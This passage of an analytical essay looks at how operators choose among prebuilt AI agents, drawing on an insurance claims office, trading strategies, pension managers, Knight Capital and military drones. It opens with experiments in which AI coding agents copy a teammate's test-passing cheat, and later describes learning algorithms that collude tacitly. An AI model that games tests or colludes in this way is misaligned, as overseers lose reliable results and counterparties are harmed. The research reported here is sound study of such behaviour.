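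Such a test would separate some agents from others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see one. But the vendor's name doesn't reliably predict how an agent will behave, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5, which almost never did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results can't establish how often cheating spreads between agents in an ordinary office. Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The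 Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board, but cautions that they probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

If one agent in the office starts cheating, replacing it may solve the problem with that agent. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with a baseline cheating rate of 32% among agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

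But the replacement agent will read the files the old one left, and other agents may already have copied the cheat. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents in which only the first had learned to cheat in training. On hard tasks, the cheating often continued after that agent was gone. In one set of chains it became more common, and the justifications for it in the code became more persuasive. Across the full range of tasks, honest solutions generally made it less common.

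Correcting the files helps only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Replacing every agent and emptying the files might do more, but it would leave in place the rule that rewarded the cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, the teams started with empty records and a statement that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated. If the office's software closes any claim whose form looks complete, new agents may likewise learn to fill in forms with invented details. The manager can't change that software by choosing a different agent.

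## Trading firms and investors that choose among strategies

Choosing among AI agents is new to most offices, but investors have chosen among automated trading strategies for decades. In these strategies, software follows set rules to buy and sell without asking anyone. Investors test strategies, put money into some and drop those that disappoint, often without seeing the code. They measure results in money every day, so researchers can check how the choices turned out. Investors have mostly been poor at picking the best strategy, and the finance industry relies on other controls to limit losses from bad choices.

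### From backtest to retirement

Firms differ in the details, but a strategy typically goes through six steps.

| Step | What the firm does | Selection or another control | Nearest equivalent in the insurance office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Runs the strategy on past market data | Selection | Running A, B and C on last year's claims |
| Independent validation | Has people who didn't build the strategy examine its design, data and results | Selection if they can only accept or reject it; another control if they can get it changed | An outside expert marks a sample of decisions |
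| Small live trial | Lets the strategy trade new data with little or no money | Selection | A decides a few claims a day while staff do the rest |
| Capital allocation | Decides how much money each strategy gets | Selection, in finer steps | None, since one agent decides every claim |
| Loss limits | Has software block orders once losses or positions reach a set amount | Another control | A cap on refusals, enforced by software outside the agents |
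| Retirement | Stops the strategy and moves the money | Switching, or running none | Replacing A with B, or with staff |

Capital allocation gives an investor more control than the insurance manager has. Someone who divides money among three strategies and cash in steps of 10% has 286 possible allocations, or about 8 bits of choice, compared with 2 bits for a manager who can pick one of three agents or none. The investor can also easily reject all three strategies by holding cash, while a manager who rejects all three agents needs staff to handle the claims.

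The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) says that a bank's model validators should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. A bank that built the model can respond to criticism by repairing it. If the bank bought a strategy it can't alter, the validators can only advise it on whether to use the strategy.

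Loss limits work differently because software can stop a strategy before anyone notices a problem. A firm may also use a loss limit to decide when to retire a strategy, but it will sometimes retire a good one. Suppose it permanently drops any strategy that has lost 10% of its starting money, and that a typical strategy's yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance that a strategy ever hits the limit is e^(−2 × its true Sharpe ratio), where the Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's return with how much that return varies. The rule eventually removes every worthless strategy, but it also removes 14% of those with an excellent ratio of 1. It is also slow, with half the worthless strategies still trading after two years.

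### How little a backtest predicts

Bailey and colleagues showed mathematically that the best of many backtests tends to look good by luck. Data from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading strategies, later made it possible to check how much this matters in practice. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 Quantopian strategies with at least six months of *out-of-sample performance*, meaning results on data not used to build or choose the strategy.

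The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of at most 0.16. If both sets of results follow bell curves, an investor who picks the better of two backtests has at most a 55% chance of getting the strategy that later does better, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Other features of the backtest were more informative, including *volatility* (how much returns vary), *maximum drawdown* (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) and whether the strategy hedged (held some investments that should gain when others lose). A program that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation among strategies it hadn't seen. By the same calculation, that is enough to pick the better of two strategies about 64% of the time.

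The program's choices also did fairly well as a portfolio, with an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.2. That was better than most portfolios of randomly chosen strategies, according to the extracts in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*. But Wiecki and colleagues warn that most of the strategies ran over the same period, so the program may have learned which kinds of strategy happened to suit that period.

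They also found that the more backtests an author had run, the further the strategy fell short of its backtest. Quantopian had a record of those backtests, which an outside buyer usually lacks.

The insurance manager could likewise look beyond an agent's average error rate. Two agents with the same average may differ in how badly they do in their worst week, or in how much their refusals vary from day to day. Nobody seems to have tested whether those features predict how claims agents perform later.

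### Strategies that banks sell

Quantopian was open to amateurs, so its results might be weak evidence about professionals. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 strategies that 17 investment banks had developed and promoted. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises their results. The average strategy had a backtest of 10.7 years and a live record of 4.6 years.

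The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% once it went live. Only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative ratios. Ratios fell by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. A complicated strategy has more parts that its maker can adjust to fit the past, so a buyer choosing between two equally good backtests should probably take the simpler strategy.

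Some products also stopped matching their descriptions. The equity value strategies were supposed to profit from shares cheap relative to measures such as a company's earnings. Their returns closely tracked those shares in backtests, but the connection disappeared in live trading. An investor who checked only the returns might not have noticed for years.

A buyer needs a long live record to discover a mistaken choice. Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1 in its backtest, but its true ratio is 73% lower, at 0.27. Its live results would take about 55 years to rise two standard errors above zero, compared with four years if its true ratio were 1. After 4.6 years, the buyer would still not know whether the strategy was any good.

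### Three months of live trading

The platform Quantiacs runs contests that include most of the six steps. Guecioueur (2023) studied 12 of them in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*. Entrants write code that trades up to 88 futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell something later at a price set now) and spend weeks refining it on past data, optionally with machine-learning tools. When the contest starts, the code trades in a simulation on new market prices for about three months. During that time, its author can't change it or approve or override its trades.

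The entrants are like a manager who picks an agent in January and has to keep it, except that they built the agent. Quantiacs chooses among the entries, scoring each by the lower of its backtest and live Sharpe ratios so that nobody can win with a lucky backtest alone. The top three entrants get 10% of the net profits on Quantiacs investments of $1 million, $750,000 and $500,000, respectively.

Across the contests, the median entrant's backtest ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.19. The median live ratio ranged from −1.21 to 1.00 and was positive in only a third of the contests. The top tenth had positive live ratios in every contest, and in ten contests those ratios exceeded 1.4.

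Those top results are less impressive than they look. A Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2. If all the entries were equally good and their returns unrelated, the middle half of the live results would span about 2.7 by luck alone. The actual span was typically 2 to 3. Some of it probably reflects real differences, because luck should produce a span smaller than 2.7 among entries that make similar trades. But a platform that picks three winners after three months is relying heavily on luck.

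Guecioueur found better evidence of skill by following the same people across contests. Their strategies improved with experience. Beginners tended to rely on familiar economic figures, such as exports and unemployment, whether or not these predicted returns. When Quantiacs added economic data to its platform, beginners gained nothing from it. More experienced entrants had Sharpe ratios over 2 units higher than those of similarly experienced people who had entered before the data were available.

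A buyer may therefore learn something from the maker's experience that they can't learn from a short live record. The insurance manager could ask how long each vendor has been building claims agents and whether its earlier ones kept performing well.

The contests also offer some evidence on how varied a menu can be. Every entrant had the same data and the same goal, yet the average correlation between the daily trading volumes of two strategies in a contest never rose above 0.4. Makers who use the same inputs don't have to produce the same agent. But beginners' preference for familiar figures affected them as a group, and a platform that chose only among beginners' entries couldn't have avoided it. (Guecioueur had no data on how the winners did with the platform's money, so the study can't settle whether Quantiacs chose well.)

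### Pension funds that hire and fire

Plan sponsors, the organisations behind pension plans, usually hire outside managers to invest the money. They are choosing people and firms rather than AI agents, but they have made thousands of these choices, with enormous sums involved. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examines 3,400 sponsors from 1994 to 2003.

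Sponsors hired managers whose earlier returns had been well above the market's, but those managers did not go on to beat it. Sponsors dismissed managers for many reasons, including poor returns. When a sponsor replaced a manager, the old manager would have earned returns just as high as the new one's.

Sponsors examine investment managers more closely than most software buyers examine products, so careless searching doesn't explain this. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) describes the usual search, which starts with a public request for proposals. Managers answer a long questionnaire about their staff, record and fees, and the sponsor often pays a consultant to help assess the answers. Two to five finalists then present to the investment committee, and officials may visit the finalists' offices.

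Goyal and colleagues examined 5,245 such decisions, worth more than $1.1 trillion in total, made by 1,336 US sponsors between 2002 and 2017. For each decision, they listed the other managers who offered the same kind of investment in that region and year. A typical manager had about a 1% chance of being picked.

| Difference between two managers | Increase in the chance of being hired |
|---|---|
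| One has a connection to the sponsor | 18% |
| One has a strong connection to the sponsor | 69% |
| One is at the 75th percentile for past returns, the other at the 25th | 29% |

These are relative increases, so an 18% rise turns a 1% chance into about 1.2%. The connections were personal relationships between people at the two organisations. They mattered most for small managers and for a sponsor's first investment with a manager, when the sponsor knows least about the manager. Connected managers did not earn higher returns, charge lower fees or take less risk for the same return, so the relationships do not appear to have given sponsors useful information about which managers were better.

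Over the three years after hiring, the chosen managers returned a total of 0.93% less, on average, than the managers the sponsors could have hired instead. Public pension systems accounted for all of the gap, and for other sponsors the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Sponsors would therefore have done at least as well, on average, by choosing at random from the list.

Sponsors may have wanted something besides returns. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a well-connected investment manager might spare trustees legal trouble or bad headlines, benefits their data can't measure. An insurance manager might likewise pick agent A because she trusts its salesman or because choosing a famous vendor is unlikely to get her fired, and a choice made for those reasons protects her more than the policyholders.

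### Whether fund managers can stand in for agents

Choosing among fund managers should be easier than choosing among prebuilt agents. A sponsor can tell a fund manager which investments to avoid, ask why a trade went wrong, threaten to leave, and see the return on all the money invested. The insurance manager can do none of this with A. If sponsors can't identify the best fund managers even with these advantages, she might seem unlikely to choose well among agents.

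But in markets, unlike in claims offices, past returns may predict little partly because other investors have already acted on them. The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors put money into a successful fund until it is too large to beat the market, because good trades are scarce. Its later returns are then ordinary even if its manager is skilled. Returns from a trading strategy can fall in a similar way when rivals start making the same trades.

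By contrast, if claims agent A reads the storm clause correctly, it can keep doing so however many insurers buy it. Its advantage over B should last until somebody changes the agent, the policy or the mix of claims. The results from finance therefore probably understate how well selection would work for the insurance manager, at least for common faults that a fair test can detect.

The evidence on sponsors is a better guide to how people choose. Sponsors chased past returns, favoured people they knew, and gained nothing from switching. None of this depends on whether they are choosing a person or a program.

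### What weak selection still achieved

Even after the steep fall in performance, 150 of the 215 bank strategies had live Sharpe ratios of zero or more. An investor can make good use of weak strategies by holding many of them. With n strategies that each have a ratio of s, equal variability and a correlation of ρ between their returns, the portfolio's ratio is

s × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If 14 strategies each have a ratio of 0.27 and their returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's ratio is about 1. If their returns have a correlation of 0.3, it is only 0.46, and adding more such strategies can't raise it above 0.5. An investor therefore only needs to avoid most of the worthless strategies and choose some that don't fail together, rather than find the best one.

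This works because gains and losses are both money, so they can cancel out. The insurance office could divide its claims among A, B and C if its software allowed it, so that no single fault would affect every policyholder. But if A refuses a family's valid claim, that family doesn't benefit when B pays someone else's false one.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US firm that carried out share orders for other brokers' customers, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

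1. Knight was preparing its order-routing software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
2. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested the function again.
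3. In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked.
4. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
5. The market opened at 9:30. On the eighth server, customers' orders switched Power Peg on, and it kept trading after the orders were complete.
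6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders that reached those servers then switched on Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost roughly $10 million a minute.

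A better choice among strategies would not have prevented this, because the danger came from how Knight installed one version of the code over another. A backtest of the new code would have shown nothing wrong, since the new code wasn't at fault, and Power Peg had no recent record to inspect.

The sixth step is particularly relevant to an operator who can only switch. When a new version seems to be failing, going back to the old one is the natural response and the only remedy such an operator has. At Knight, going back spread the fault from one server to eight. The insurance manager would take a similar risk if she put B back to work after six months without checking that it still worked with the office's other software.

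A loss limit could have helped, even though choosing among strategies couldn't. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. At a steady rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million within the first second. That is faster than anyone watching a screen could react, so only a machine could have enforced the limit in time.

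### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Knight's fault cost the firm money, which gave it a strong reason to fix the fault. But some faults earn money for whoever runs the strategy. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market where several trading algorithms learned by trial and error how much to trade. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they couldn't send one another messages, but they still learned to earn more than they could have under competition.

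An invented example shows why buying fewer shares can be more profitable. Two algorithms have correct information that a share is worth £12 more than its price, and each thousand shares bought by either algorithm raises the price by £1.

| What they buy | First algorithm's profit | Second algorithm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares each | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| 3,000 shares each | £18,000 | £18,000 |
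| 4,000 and 3,000 shares | £20,000 | £15,000 |

Both traders do better if both buy less, but each can gain by buying more while the other buys less. Competition should therefore push them towards 4,000 shares each. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways their algorithms avoided this.

When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms could tell from the price whether a rival had bought too much. They learned to trade cautiously as long as the price stayed where they expected, and to trade aggressively for a while if it didn't. A rival that bought 4,000 shares gained £2,000 once, then lost £2,000 on every later trade until the aggressive trading ended. Firms that fix prices illegally punish members that break the agreement in much the same way.

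When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously for a less sophisticated reason. Aggressive trades sometimes did badly by chance, and after a few such results an algorithm stopped making them, so it never corrected its low estimate of their value. When a cautious trade did unusually well by chance, the algorithm repeated it and soon learned its true value. Over time, all the algorithms became more cautious, and each profited from the others' caution.

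Selecting algorithms by profit makes this worse. Suppose two firms each try several algorithms in live markets and fund whichever earns most. A pair that holds back makes £18,000 a trade and a pair that competes makes £16,000, so the firms keep the pair that holds back, without needing to know why it earns more. The people who trade with them get less accurate prices and have no say in the choice.

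A backtest would not expose the behaviour either. Recorded prices don't react to what a new strategy does, so no rival punishes it or holds back in response. The collusion appears only in live trading, where it looks like skill. The agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating they could read in a teammate's files. These algorithms need only price data to collude, so separating their files would not stop them.

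The evidence comes from simulations with simple algorithms and few traders, and real markets are more complicated. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described the research on collusion as theoretical in a speech covered in National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*. But regulators consider the danger plausible. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed it in *Monsters in the deep* (2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he traced the risk of collusion to algorithms that maximise profit without constraint. He added that neural networks might learn to profit by making an outside shock worse. In a live trial during a bad week, those profits would also look like the result of skill.

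The insurance office has a similar problem if it chooses agents by how little they pay out, because an agent that wrongly refuses valid claims wins the comparison. A longer trial or a larger sample doesn't help, since measuring payouts more accurately makes the company more likely to pick the wrong agent.

### What regulators add to selection

Financial regulators expect firms to choose their strategies carefully, but they also require controls that still work when a firm chooses badly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls on their orders.

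The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, go further. An investment firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once on every exchange it uses ("kill functionality"). It must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and must review and validate its systems every year. New algorithms start under preset limits, such as caps on the number and value of their orders.

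The kill switch lets every firm stop all its strategies, whichever ones it has chosen. But cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades. At Knight, the switch would have stopped the losses from growing but left the firm with whatever it had already bought. Restricting orders in advance protects against the harm from such trades.

Under the same regulation, a firm that buys software stays fully responsible for its obligations and must know enough about the product to meet them. A trading firm in the insurance manager's position therefore couldn't defend itself by blaming the vendor. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reports Hall's warning that heads of trading will also be held responsible if AI strategies go wrong.

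SR 26-2, the US guidance from April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had shaped how banks check their models. It mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets. It recommends validating a model before its first use. If a bank can't wait, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. It also recommends that banks consider risk across all their models together, including shared data and assumptions that could make several fail at once. Someone who compares strategies one at a time could easily overlook these shared weaknesses.

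The guidance allows for vendors withholding the code, data and methods behind the models they sell. The bank should still learn how a bought model works and how well it performs, and should keep comparing its output with actual results. But most of the guidance's remedies for declining performance depend on the bank being able to adjust the output, recalibrate the model or have it rebuilt. The insurance manager could follow nearly all the advice on testing and monitoring and still be unable to make any of these changes.

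A footnote in the guidance also excludes the systems that would matter most to her, generative and agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving", though it says that a bank's own risk management should still guide the controls on them. The rest of the guidance isn't binding either, since a bank faces no criticism just for ignoring it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies behind the guidance, mentions plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. The US futures regulator is at a similar stage. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes a forum scheduled for 28 October on whether the regulator's existing rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf.

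Regulators may have some time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) covers a joint survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that asked financial firms how much freedom they give their AI agents.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
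| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also sees firms using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she warns in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that this could change quickly.

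Her main concern about trading is that agents at many firms may react to the same news in the same way, all selling at once and turning a fall in prices into a crash, even if each agent is doing exactly what its owner wanted. No single firm can address this by choosing well. A firm that tested its agent alone would find nothing wrong with it, and switching to a rival product wouldn't help the market if the rival reacted the same way. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall too warned, in November 2026, that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

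The Bank of England has widened its focus accordingly. Its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* relied on firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms to control AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions. Breeden now asks whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets and find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. If the simulations identify such features, a buyer could check for them before choosing an agent.

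Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does. She instead raises the possibility of building public goals into what agents aim for, which only their makers could do. She also suggests market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash, much as exchanges' existing circuit breakers pause trading after a sharp fall. A market-wide switch would let someone other than the firms that chose the agents decide to run none of them. This matters because a firm whose agent is making money from a crash has no reason to stop it.

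## Autonomous weapons and the choice of their software

The US Air Force is assembling a set of agents to choose from, much like the insurance manager's. Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, it has ordered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and it separately buys agents from competing firms to pilot them. On 24 February 2026, one of these drones switched agents in flight.

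The drone was a YFQ-44A, built by the US company Anduril. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, it took off and flew itself to an agreed point, where Shield AI's software, Hivemind, took control and ran a list of planned tests. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the tests before the drone landed. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) adds that Hivemind's tasks included handling changes to its mission during the flight. General Atomics' MQ-20 drone has also switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program.

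### Two layers of software

The switch was possible because the drone's software has two layers. *Flight autonomy* keeps the aircraft in the air and safe. *Mission autonomy* decides how to carry out the task, and one officer in the programme calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat". When a person orders a take-off, the mission software directs the flight software, which moves the aircraft. The two layers connect through a government-owned standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Any mission software that follows this standard should work on any aircraft that does too.

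Fitting the software to an aircraft still takes work. Shield AI needs only weeks to put its Hivemind software on a new aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, but an Anduril executive called the job on the YFQ-44A a "significant technical endeavor".

This design makes switching safer than in the insurance office, because the flight software should keep the drone steady while one mission agent replaces another. In the office, nothing manages a half-decided claim when B takes over from A. But in the drone flight, Anduril made its switch after Hivemind had finished its tests, so the flight provides no evidence about switching in the middle of a manoeuvre, when an overseer would most want to replace a failing agent.

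Changing the mission software also can't repair a fault in the layer below. In April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, the other drone in the programme, crashed during a test. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics had to correct the software. If that autopilot belonged to the flight layer, as seems likely, every available mission agent would have depended on the same faulty calculation.

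### Who can choose and who can direct

Several groups influence what the drone does, and the power to choose its software is separate from the power to order it to fire.

| Who | Power over the choice of agent | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force programme officials | Decide which vendors compete and whose software becomes the main one | Set requirements and withhold part of the fee |
| Software vendors | Decide what to offer | Build, train and update the agents |
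| The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit | Can report which agents work well | Develops tactics and asks for improvements |
| The person directing the drone | None that the Air Force has announced | Gives basic directions, sets limits and orders weapons released |

Anduril, which built the aircraft and one of the two agents, says it also made the switch between agents in February.

The Air Force relies on the last row of the table for control over the use of force. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will still decide whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, a general says the tests showed that the drone can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". Trevithick (2026) reports in *YFQ-44A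 Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that in July, Lattice took in data on a simulated target's position and movement, an operator ordered the drone to attack it, and the drone fired.

Unlike the insurance manager, this operator has the power to approve a single action before it happens. But she may know the target only through what the software shows her, and the laboratory studies of automation bias found that people tend to follow automated prompts. In that case, whoever chooses the software also chooses part of what she sees when she decides.

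The February flight tested interchangeable software, not oversight. The switch from Hivemind came when the first list of tests was complete, so nobody had to notice a fault. The Air Force's own reason for the shared standard is commercial. Its *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) says the standard prevents "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. To test oversight, the Air Force could plant a fault in one agent without telling the operator when it would appear. It would then record how long she took to switch, what the drone did in the meantime and whether the second agent handled the situation.

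### What the Air Force has chosen, and on what evidence

As of early December 2026, the Air Force has not settled on one agent. In June it put six firms in a pool with six-year contracts and paid three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, to develop their software further. Anduril's Lattice had not been under consideration for this first batch of drones in February, so a new option was added within four months. The insurance manager can't count on new agents being added to the list.

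The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says that the three awards were based on the firms' ability to meet demanding schedule and affordability requirements. After six months, officials will compare each agent's performance with what the drones need for their first operational use and keep one or two vendors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the remaining software must meet that standard by summer 2027, when the Air Force will choose one.

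The public will probably learn little about the evidence. Both types of drone have now fired a missile at a digital target, and both will join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Air Force said it would release only limited details afterwards. Flight tests alone can't establish much about rare faults. If an agent completed 20 independent tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Simulations can supply thousands more trials, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate.

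The Air Force has more influence over its vendors than the insurance manager has over hers. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, and the price depends partly on their feedback and the software's performance in combat. It can order licences from any of the six firms, and it plans a large comparison of their products after three years. A vendor that expects to lose money over a fault has a reason to fix it. However, a performance measure that counted targets destroyed but not attacks rightly held back would favour an aggressive agent, much as a bonus for low payouts favours a harsh one.

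These decisions are also much slower than the switch in February. The drone changed agents within one flight, but the Air Force will take a year to choose its main software and may not compare the whole field again until the third year. In a war, an operator could replace a faulty agent quickly only if the drone already carried a second agent that the Air Force had approved and she had the authority to turn it on.

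The agents will keep changing. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, wants vendors to respond to operators every day and says the first version is "just the first step". Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, compares the present agents to student pilots, who must master the basics before they get harder tasks. Starting with basic tasks is a sensible way to limit the harm from an untested agent, but frequent updates make earlier tests less informative. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects that crews will have to learn how each change affects their own work as well as the drone.

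Jensen would also like a language model to explain, after a flight, what the agent did and why. This capability is still in development. Accurate explanations would give the Air Force some of the answerability that agent A, the claims agent, can't provide. But a language model can also give a plausible reason that is false, so somebody would need to check its explanations against the flight data.

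### Choosing a mode in Aegis and Patriot

Air defence crews have chosen among prebuilt behaviours for decades, though they choose between modes of one machine rather than rival products. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, describes the modes of the Navy's Aegis system in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the most manual mode, sailors carry out each step of an attack by hand. Intermediate modes automate more of the work but leave the firing to a person. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches set criteria unless somebody stops it.

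A captain who turns on Auto-Special no longer decides each shot, but she has much more control than the insurance manager. Her crew can set the criteria, apply different ones to different threats, and return to manual control. However, manual control is not always safer. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire after misreading accurate information. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

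The Army's Patriot system offers a simpler choice between two modes. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve an attack, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, described several failures that came together:

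1. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria for recognising such missiles were too general.
2. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working.
3. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had paid little attention to false alarms.
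5. They fired. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

Requiring human approval would have shown the same false label to a crew who had learned to believe it. The mode was a real option for controlling a machine that fires too readily, but close to a pseudo-option for one that misidentifies its target, because all the modes relied on the same classification.

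The F/A-18 case shows that a mode can also interact with other controls. In Scharre's account, a battery had detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had designed Patriot to counter, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

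A rough calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose that every flight passed one battery and that the system mistook one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. There would be about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. If there were 500 real missiles instead, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be false. The best mode for one war can therefore be a poor choice for another, even if the system works the same way in both.

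The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training. A crew cannot make those changes by turning a switch. Institutions also influence which mode seems normal. According to the CSET study that also covered Patriot crews, the Army leaned towards trusting the machine, while the Navy leaned towards trusting the people who ran Aegis.

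### Where meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that used it in 2013 to argue against fully autonomous weapons. Its premises were that people would find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that pressing a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not control in any substantial sense.

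The second premise also applies to the person who chooses the software. If being able to press "fire" isn't enough for meaningful oversight, being able to replace Hivemind with Lattice can't be enough by itself either.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea for Article 36 in a 2016 briefing paper. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. (The philosophical account that requires tracking and tracing came two years later.)

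The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out a more detailed position in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and turn them off.

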